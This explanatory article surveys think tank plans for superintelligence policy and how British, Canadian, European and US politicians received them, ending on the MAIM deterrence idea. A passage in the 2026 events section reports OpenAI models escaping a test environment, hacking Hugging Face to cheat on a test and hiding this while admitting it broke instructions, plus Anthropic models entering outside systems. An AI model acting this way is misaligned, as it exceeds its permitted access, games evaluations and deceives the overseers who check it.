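# Think tank proposals for superintelligence and how politicians received them

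## What superintelligence policy is about and who writes it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build it. Superintelligence policy is the debate over what governments should do about these efforts. Proposals range from doing nothing to a worldwide ban. In 2025 and 2026, many of the detailed plans came from think tanks, which research public policy and try to influence it. Politicians then had to decide whether to adopt, ignore or attack these plans.

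### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Most writers treat it as the stage before superintelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes the usual progression from single-task systems to AGI to machines that surpass people in every domain. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets a higher threshold in a policy paper covered in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, which defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". That threshold rises as AI tools improve, because the humans in the comparison can use them too.

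Compute means the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Because it is physical, anyone who wants to limit AI development can count and inspect it. Andrea Miotti, founder of the British campaign group ControlAI, wrote in the magazine Persuasion that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print them, and one American firm, Nvidia, designs most of them. The data centres that house the chips draw as much power as small cities, and satellites can see them. Miotti expects compute to become harder to track within years, as better algorithms and smaller chips cut the resources a developer needs. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London foreign affairs institute Chatham House, questions whether controls on valuable chips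 or models can fully stop their spread even now.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train a modern model on huge quantities of data rather than writing it line by line, and the result is largely opaque even to them. They can test how the model behaves, but good behaviour in a test does not show what it will do in situations nobody tested. Much of the disagreement over policy is about how soon, if ever, researchers will be able to predict what a model will do in those situations.

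Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. People at AI companies now choose the experiments, write the training code and judge the results. If AI systems take over those jobs and do them faster, the next model will arrive sooner, and it may be a better researcher than the last one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement when it runs with little or no human involvement. How fast it would run is uncertain, since even a very capable researcher needs compute and time to run experiments. The concern for governments is that they might have only months to respond, while laws take years to pass.

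A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models. As models improve, a rule that applies to "frontier models" covers different systems each year unless its drafters fix a threshold.

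### Why the wording matters to a lawmaker

A legislator who wants to ban superintelligence has to specify what companies may not build, whereas an essayist can leave the term vague. Two bills from 2026 define it quite differently.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level and, separately, any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matches people is AGI on the usual definition, so the ban would apply a full stage before superintelligence. The summary also does not specify which humans AI should be compared with.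 A lawyer could argue that some products already on sale qualify if the standard is an average adult, but far fewer do if it is the best expert in each field.

According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the British bill's test is whether a system can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The bill contains no comparison with human intelligence. A specialised hacking system that could shut down police and military communications might therefore meet the test even if it were useless at everything else, but a system that could only do mathematics would not meet it, even if it outclassed every living mathematician.

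Both tests share the weakness that inspectors can measure a system's capabilities only after someone has trained it, when a forbidden system may already exist. That is a reason to regulate the inputs as well, and the British bill would have the state monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to building superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence differently, as a system that can independently compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. The group thinks this could become the first definition of superintelligence in any law, if Parliament passes the amendment.

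British ministers have avoided all such definitions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cited "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but said the possibility of their development deserved serious attention. The government gave the House of Lords much the same answer in January 2026, in an exchange on Westminster Brief.

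The word "superintelligence" has become harder to use in Washington. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official documents. The order, which the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprinted, leaves existing regulations and contracts as they are. It defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations towards goals set by people, such as a program that scores loan applications. In the order, Trump also asks his science adviser to draft a definition for Congress to enact, so lawmakers who mean the older and much narrower idea may have to specify that in future bills.

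### Who writes the proposals

Think tanks influence policy through their staff, who publish reports, brief legislators and their aides, testify at hearings, talk to journalists and sometimes take jobs in government. They offer a worked-out position, often with replies to likely objections, to ministers and senators who have small offices and are new to the subject. The organisations that write about superintelligence fall roughly into four kinds, and it helps a reader to know which kind produced a plan.

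Contract research institutes carry out studies that clients commission. The best known is the RAND Corporation, which grew out of an American air force project in the 1940s and still does much of its work for government departments. These institutes often have access to officials and sensitive information that others lack, but the client usually chooses the question.

Other institutes start from a political philosophy or are close to a party. The Center for American Progress is aligned with the Democrats, while the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute argue for free markets and limited government. Their general conclusions are easy to predict, so their work is most informative when it reaches an unexpected conclusion, or when opponents reach the same conclusion from different premises. That happened in the summer of 2026 over the export controls described below.

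AI policy nonprofits are newer and work mainly or only on AI. Many of their staff are more familiar with the technical literature than with party politics. One of these nonprofits, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a survey of the field by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues. It compares nine broad strategies for getting through the arrival of powerful AI by how feasible each is and how well it guards against three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war caused by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group of people.

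Campaign groups campaign for a particular law. ControlAI, which wants superintelligence prohibited, says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill in September 2026. In their publications, campaign groups argue for one side, often well, and are unlikely to say much about the case against it.

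The four kinds are not sharply separated. Chatham House fits none of them well, and a nonprofit that publishes research may be lobbying for a bill a few months later. Frontier developers, the businesses that any regulation would cover, also write policy papers.

### The options, from least to most restrictive

Most of the proposals amount to one of six courses of action, or a mixture of them. In order of how much they restrict development, they are:

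1. Leave it to the market. Companies build and release what they choose, and existing law on fraud, negligence and competition deals with any harm afterwards.
2. Prepare the state. Governments let development run on but get themselves ready for the results, with expert staff, testing bodies, emergency plans and changes to tax and welfare. OpenAI's paper belongs mostly here, with ideas such as a public wealth fund and written plans for containing a dangerous model that has already spread.
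3. Deter rivals. States threaten to sabotage any country that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, and development short of that point continues.
4. Pace development. Companies or regulators deliberately slow the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it.
5. Agree a verified slowdown. States sign an agreement to slow AI development and accept inspections or technical checks on whether they are keeping to it.
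6. Prohibit. The law forbids anyone to develop superintelligence, first in one country and eventually, its supporters hope, in all of them.

The order is approximate. Deterrence, for instance, does not restrict a country's own companies, but a state targeted by sabotage would find it more restrictive than any regulation. Delaney and colleagues also sort their nine strategies by other criteria, including how far governments take part in development and how centralised it becomes. Some measures, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies, look worthwhile under almost all of the nine. Others, such as widening the American lead over China, make sense if the goal is for the United States to develop superintelligence first, but much less sense if the goal is to preserve a balance of power.

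Delaney and colleagues trace these differences to factual questions that nobody can yet settle, including how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the standing of states. Someone who expects superintelligence in forty years has little reason to support anything beyond the second option, while someone who expects it in four years and thinks alignment is unsolved will find the first three reckless.

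### What changed in 2026

At the start of 2026 this was still a specialist argument. Five events between April and November brought it into ordinary politics.

On 7 April Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public because of its skill at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for exceptional security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before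 attackers had a comparable tool.

The Trump administration had until then opposed almost any control on AI companies. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the weeks that followed as a series of zigzags. Trump put off an executive order on advanced models to avoid endangering the American lead over China, then signed a slimmer version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and one clause bars reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing.

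Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much harder line, sending Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal publication Lawfare reported that the directive was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

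The letter gave no detailed reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. The company argued that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in statute. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

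Critics on both sides concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the directive the preclearance regime that the June order had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress agreed, but argued that Congress should give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review and public disclosure. Chatham House made the point that matters most for superintelligence, which is that controls on release do not slow development. A company can keep building a more powerful model while the last one waits for approval.

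On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). One of them was an unreleased system more capable than GPT-5.6. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide what they were doing, while acknowledging to one another that it broke their instructions. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) notes that OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI's public products behave, but much better evidence that a developer can lose control of a system inside its own laboratory.

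Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet, a more ordinary failure than a deliberate escape. Politicians did not dwell on the difference, and Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced his bill.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. There had been similar resignations before, but this time a senior colleague who was staying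 publicly backed the researcher who left. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, in The American Conservative, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called Coxon correct and put the chance of a catastrophe that causes human extinction above 10 percent. These are two insiders' judgements, not measurements of the risk, but they made it difficult to dismiss the fear as one that only outsiders held.

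Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, but Trump rejected the idea. On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). On 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that this gives them the power to subpoena AI companies from January 2027.

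## Proposals to prepare the state in Britain, Canada and Europe

When the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, users in Britain, Canada and Europe lost access to them, and their own governments had no say. Google DeepMind is based in Britain but belongs to an American company, and the other leading developers are in the United States and China. Most of the advice that British, Canadian and European think tanks give ministers therefore concerns what a government can change by itself: how ministries plan for superintelligence, who advises them and how much of their own work they give to AI.

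### Policy Exchange's plan for Whitehall

Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank in London, published the main British plan, *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz 2025), on 9 June 2025. Its author, Ed de Minckwitz, had been a special adviser to two Conservative prime ministers and then chief of staff to Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister. The paper argued that Britain's political and regulatory structures do not fit the speed and scale of the technology, and that without reform the country risks falling behind economically and geopolitically.

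City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* gives the fullest press account of the 107-page report. The plan centres on an Office for Superintelligence, modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that checks the government's finances. The office would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how ready the government is. Every department would have an AI minister, and these ministers would sit on a superintelligence council that produces rolling five- and ten-year strategies. Senior officials would have to train in AI, and the civil service would set up training programmes for people who want a career in advanced technology.

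The plan assumes there is not much time. In *Can AI do it better?*, the newspaper article that opened the project, de Minckwitz expected AGI in "the coming years, if not sooner". By AGI he meant what most writers call superintelligence. He thought it reasonable to assume that within five to ten years superintelligent systems would be widely used to draft regulations and simulate the effects of policy. He also wanted a much smaller state. The civil service had grown from 384,000 people in June 2016 to 514,000 in December 2024, and he suggested that 250,000 could do the job far better in 2030.

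Many of his examples, however, do not need superintelligence. He wanted benefit decisions to draw directly on health records, and school systems to identify children entitled to free meals. Ordinary software can do both once departments share their data, so Britain would gain from much of the plan even if AI progress stalled. But a government could carry out the whole efficiency programme, save the money and still be no better prepared for an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

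### What an Office for Superintelligence could and could not do

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), created in 2010, forecasts the economy and the public finances and judges whether the chancellor is on course to meet the government's own fiscal rules. It cannot set a tax or veto a budget, and its influence comes from the forecasts and judgments it publishes. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, and the missing forecast added to alarm in the bond markets.

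An Office for Superintelligence could use publicity in much the same way. It might ask the Department for Work and Pensions how it would keep paying benefits and state pensions during a cyberattack by AI agents, and then publish the answer. In November 2026 someone attacked that department, apparently with the help of AI tools. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, then asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. A standing auditor could have done that review a year earlier.

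In other respects the comparison with the OBR is weak. A fiscal rule sets a number, such as a limit on borrowing, so an outsider can check whether the government will meet it. Nobody has a comparable number for readiness. The OBR also has a legal right to the government's figures, whereas the new office would need information about unreleased models from companies that are mostly American, and little in British law would oblige them to supply it. De Minckwitz also wanted the office both to guide public bodies and to audit them, so it would sometimes be auditing the results of its own advice. The OBR avoids this because it doesn't give policy advice.

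The office would have no power over the technology. If it learned that a developer was close to recursive self-improvement, it could warn ministers, but they would have the same few options as before. The warning might give them a few more months to prepare, which would be useful if departments already had workable plans.

### Hague, Narayan and the government's response

William Hague, a former Conservative leader, wrote the foreword. He thought supporters of AI had won the argument for embracing it and now faced the harder job of "reimagining the very structures of government". City AM lists endorsements from Dowden, Simon Case and Kanishka Narayan. Dowden's is weak evidence of the plan's merit, since de Minckwitz used to work for him. Case had been cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service, so he knew well what such a reorganisation would involve. Narayan was then a Labour backbencher,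 but within three months Starmer made him the junior minister for AI, and in July 2026 Burnham made him the first AI minister to attend Cabinet.

Narayan cautiously supported preparation before he became AI minister. Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* reports that in late 2024 he told a meeting of researchers and policymakers to discuss catastrophic and everyday risks together, in a "yes, and" way. His position has been less clear since he became a Cabinet-level minister. At Labour's conference in September 2026, he claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his reasons as being that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of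 doing a bill".

Neither reason holds up well. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material may have to pay the owners if they sue, but this is a commercial risk and probably not a crime. The courts have not settled whether developers are liable even for that. In the best-known British case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The government is also trying hard to build more data centres, so the current shortage is a poor substitute for a ban. Narayan put capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, although his former department had estimated 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024, and forecasts for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts.

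Within weeks, in an October speech, he said that Britain was crossing the threshold into "the age of superintelligence", the phrase in Policy Exchange's title, and that a breach of the country's cyber defences was "likely, if not inevitable" (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). Asked about human extinction in a December interview, he said he was "incredibly worried about it". His remedy was to build the technology in Britain, shaped by British values (LBC, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). That may reduce dependence on foreign companies, but it does much less to prevent extinction, because a system that nobody can control is just as dangerous if it is built in Britain.

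The table sets Policy Exchange's recommendations beside the nearest thing the government had announced by early December 2026.

| Policy Exchange, June 2025 | Nearest British measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Superintelligence | AI Security Institute, which dates from 2023 and moved to the prime minister's office in July 2026 | Tests companies' models; does not audit departments; belongs to the government |
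| Superintelligence council | AI Cabinet Committee under the prime minister, announced on 30 November 2026 | No departmental AI ministers to sit on it |
| AI minister in every department | One AI minister who attends Cabinet, since July 2026 | One post for the whole government |
| Rolling five-year and ten-year plans | AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy | No rolling plans in the announcement |
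| Mandatory training for senior officials | None in the July or November announcements | |

The government adopted none of these in the form that de Minckwitz proposed, but the new committee comes close to his council. It is unclear whether he influenced it. 10 Downing Street does not mention Policy Exchange, and the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives a different model for the taskforce, the unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Hague had also made a similar suggestion earlier, in June 2023, when he and Tony Blair called for an AI taskforce that would report directly to the prime minister in the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose*.

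Burnham's own account suggests that persuasion inside government and events influenced him. He told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* also reports that he read out a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI capabilities might outrun the ability to control them. The letter put an expert warning in front of the public, which is roughly what de Minckwitz had wanted his proposed office to do. But the institute published it at the prime minister's request, whereas the OBR publishes its findings whether or not the chancellor likes them.

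The July reorganisation also had drawbacks. On the day he took office, Burnham promoted Narayan and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run AI policy since 2023. Matt Clifford, the former government adviser whose recommendations Policy Exchange had built on, called the abolition "a big mistake". Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, also worries that civil servants leave when ministers keep reorganising them. The Institute for Government, which studies how Whitehall works, puts the initial cost of a new department at £15 million or more, and the cost of lost working time at far more. Plans to restructure the state tend to leave out such losses, which matter more than usual here because the people most likely to leave have skills that AI companies will pay for.

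### From guarding against AI to governing with it

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, published a discussion paper on preparing Britain for superintelligence on 27 September 2023, before the Policy Exchange report. *Tipping Point* (Axiotes and Bolland, 2023) called for more high-skilled visas, schemes to monitor AI and "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete to supervise companies under rules the government sets. It also proposed a British Compute Reserve because, according to the institute's summary, private laboratories had so much more computing power than universities that they were crowding them out of safety research. It suggested cash prizes for solving open research questions, such as how to stop large models making things up.

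Most of the paper's proposals were about funding research and attracting people, and hardly any were about how ministries work. The government founded its own safety institute five weeks later, but it had been planning that for months, so little of that was due to the paper. People around the think tank also did not stay worried. Miles Saltiel, a senior fellow there, now describes AI programs as "smart autocomplete" and thinks the warnings from Silicon Valley are partly a sales pitch to investors. He adds in *AI* that Britain has little say over a pause in development anyway.

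In September 2026 the Tony Blair Institute published *Leading in the Age of AI*. In it, Keegan McBride, the institute's director of science and technology, argued that a government that thinks only about the dangers of AI will fall behind one that learns to govern with it. He was applying to ministers a point he had made a year earlier in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (McBride, 2025), that people who study the AI race count chips, energy and talent but neglect bureaucracy.

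According to The National, McBride wants a unit at the centre of government that uses AI to spot threats and to simulate the results of a policy before ministers commit to it. Departments would share data through secure systems, and a form of institutional memory would preserve past decisions and the lessons from them. The principle is to "automate intelligence to elevate judgment", meaning that AI sets out the options while politicians decide which risks to accept and answer for the result.

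That line between advice and decision is hard to maintain in practice. If a minister receives one simulation with one recommended option and has ten minutes to read it, the minister formally makes the decision, but the system's output largely determines it. Such use of AI has already begun. When LBC asked Narayan in December about a newspaper report that officials were using AI to write policy papers, he defended the practice in terms close to McBride's. He wanted the technology to handle research and drafting so that public servants could concentrate on judgment (LBC). But officials often discover while drafting a policy that it does not work.

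The government would also have to choose whose models to use. New Statesman (2026) describes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind putting a similar vision to ministers, in which language models would take over civil servants' administrative duties. He may well be right about what the models can do, but his company sells them. A British simulation unit that ran on an American model would stop working if the US government cut off access to the model. An AI-enabled state therefore needs a fallback, either a model it can run on its own machines or enough people who can still do the work without one.

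### Canada's five futures

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, among them intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the workshop summary by Cass-Beggs and da Mota published in 2026, lists dangers to national security from adopting AI too slowly and from adopting it too much. The first danger is economic and military decline, and the second is the gradual displacement of people from decisions.

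The organisers built their scenarios for 2030 from three unknowns: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are close to the frontier. In the mildest scenario, progress stalls and the main problem is criminals and terrorists misusing existing AI. In the next, AI stops just short of AGI and stays mostly under its users' control, but it transforms the economy and people gradually lose control over decisions. Two scenarios involve superintelligence that its owners can control. The danger is war between the owners if there are several, and worldwide tyranny if there is only one. In the last scenario, nobody can control the superintelligence, and humanity's existence is at risk.

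Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest promoting adoption and strengthening cyber defences if AI progress stalls, and managing disruption and coordinating regulation in the near-AGI scenario. A national government can start on all of these. For each of the three scenarios with superintelligence, they propose only international cooperation. That seriously limits what any of the proposals from Policy Exchange and the Tony Blair Institute could achieve. Better ministries would help a country through the milder scenarios, but in the others the outcome depends mainly on what a few states and companies agree among themselves.

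The recommendations go further than one might expect from a workshop co-hosted by a government department. One is to stop anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate and qualified process. Others are arms control between the leading AI powers, limits on AI in areas such as nuclear launch, and safeguards against any person or faction, including a company's chief executive, taking control. These recommendations are not Canadian policy. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text does not necessarily reflect their views or those of their organisations.

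Canadian ministers concentrated on industry. In May 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, created a ministry for AI and gave it to Evan Solomon, a former journalist. In Toronto Life's *I was such a nerd*, Solomon describes his job as developing a "sovereign AI strategy", with more homegrown research and $2 billion for domestic data centres. He thought the previous government had spent too long looking for a perfect set of rules. When the interviewer asked whether AI was a threat, he mentioned privacy, safety and jobs, then talked about the new jobs it had created. He did not mention the workshop. The officials who attended may have used it in work that is not public, as is normal for a security exercise, but no public decision can be traced to it.

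*AI Scenarios 2030*, from Britain's Government Office for Science, updates a set of scenarios from 2023 and combines six uncertainties into five possible futures. The scenarios deliberately leave out anything the British government might do, so that departments can test their own policies against each one. This makes them more useful for checking an existing plan than for helping a minister decide what to do.

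### Europe's request for a report

In 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) started from her remark and asked whether Europe was ready. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, jointly published the paper in December 2025, and it came out again in May 2026 with the same content.

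The paper reviews about 300 reports and studies and gives 2030 to 2040 as a plausible window for AGI, possibly earlier. The review stopped in November 2025, so it does not cover the models of 2026, which are a reason to give the earlier dates more weight.

In the Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI*, Negele and colleagues judge Europe's readiness in three ways: whether governments know what is happening at the frontier, how strong Europe's position in the industry is, and whether its policies would cope. They write that policymakers without leading companies nearby often depend on outsiders to tell them what the technology can do, and struggle to check what they are told. Germany, the EU's largest economy, does not take part in some of the main international forums on AI safety. European developers trail the frontier by six to twelve months. Europe hosts only 5 per cent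 of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its electricity costs much more than America's. Negele and colleagues find that European policy is becoming more ambitious but that there is no overall strategy for AGI.

The paper proposes that von der Leyen commission an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 study of European competitiveness. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI and stay sovereign, how its institutions can adapt to rapid change, and how it can help keep international relations stable.

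The case for commissioning a report is that one with the standing of Draghi's might get 27 states to accept one account of the problem, which no think tank can do. Draghi had been a prime minister and the head of the European Central Bank, and governments that had ignored many papers on productivity found it awkward to ignore his. But a major inquiry takes about a year, and the member states then have to agree to pay for its recommendations, which they have been slow to do with Draghi's. On the earlier timelines for superintelligence, much of the period the report was meant to prepare for would be over by then.

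### What is left to countries without leading developers

One course is to build a domestic industry. Narayan oversees a £500 million fund for British AI companies and wants to triple data centre capacity by 2030. He aims to use global technology "on your terms", but does not promise independence (Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan*). Even that will be difficult, because OpenAI has already pulled out of a large British data centre project, blaming regulation and energy costs (The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). A paper included in the Tony Blair Institute's *Shaping policy & debate* instead advises middle powers to invest in open tools and standards that turn other people's models into useful products.

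Other proposals aim to increase the state's bargaining power. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Burnham's taskforce should work towards guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) would have Britain aim to lead the countries behind the United States and China. On this view, the energy, grid connections, laboratories and factories that turn cheap machine intelligence into goods will be scarce, so the government should find and clear the blockages. But having something other countries need does not always give a government much influence. Europe has ASML's chip-printing machines, yet Negele and colleagues conclude that its main levers provide limited influence.

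Britain's best asset so far has been its expertise. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The Budget in November 2026 added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. But Britain's influence depends on American consent. The White House later barred Britain from the newest American models, and Narayan had to lobby to get the decision reversed (LBC).

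Diplomacy is the remaining option, and the Canadian scenarios suggest that it matters most if superintelligence arrives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise governments outside the leading group to prepare agreements that the AI powers can join later, even if those powers refuse to cooperate now. Burnham's plan to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda in 2027 is one such attempt. Saltiel would dismiss it as one of the platitudes of the powerless. He is right that Britain cannot make Washington or Beijing sign anything, but a draft with working definitions and inspection methods takes few resources to prepare, and without it a frightened superpower would have to start from scratch.

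## Superintelligence Strategy and the idea of deterrence between states

A race to superintelligence would mainly be between the United States and China. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how the two might get through such a race without a war or either one dominating the world. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, and moved to Meta a few months later to lead its effort to build superintelligence.

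*Superintelligence Strategy* has three parts. The first, deterrence, concerns rival states and contains the idea that made the paper well known, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, so that no state attempts one.

The second part, nonproliferation, concerns terrorists and criminals. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that AI could do the work of a skilled hacker or virologist for anyone who got hold of it. They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to protect their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from thieves, and safeguards to block dangerous requests. The priorities of the third part, competitiveness, are chip factories in the United States and a legal framework for AI agents, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center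 for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*.

These last two parts met little opposition. The United States already restricted exports of AI chips, and even Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, supported much of the advice on both. Almost all of the debate since then has been about deterrence.

### How MAIM would work

MAIM starts from the dangers a government would face if a rival got far ahead in AI. A state with the only superintelligence could design new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares its advantage to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. Promises of good behaviour would do little to reassure other states. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia would take no comfort from a US assurance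 that American superintelligence was for peaceful purposes. The rival might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too.

The gap between the two sides' AI capabilities matters more than the level either has reached. American and Chinese developers are probably only months apart, and if that lasts, neither government has much reason to attack. But a lead of a few months could become very large if one side started recursive self-improvement, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks therefore treats that step, for example thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, as the clearest sign of a bid for dominance.

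Rivals must also be able to see this happening. Satellites can spot large data centres, and spies can follow the work of a company's scientists. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies remarkably lax. They expect recursive self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

A state that became alarmed would then move up a ladder of actions:

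1. Espionage, to learn how far the rival has got.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the model comes out worse.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power supply they depend on.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down, and also shows how serious the attacker is.

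If every government expects its rivals to attack such a project, secretly racing to build superintelligence looks wasteful and likely to start a war. Each would do better to develop AI more slowly, where the others can see it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like MAIM will arise without anyone planning it, but that states must work to keep it stable. They advise governments to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, avoid hardening them too heavily and move towards inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to depend on this arrangement for some years, until they can rely on verification instead. AI 2040, a later plan for a verified slowdown, includes a related threat called "mutually assured compute destruction".

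### When sabotage pays

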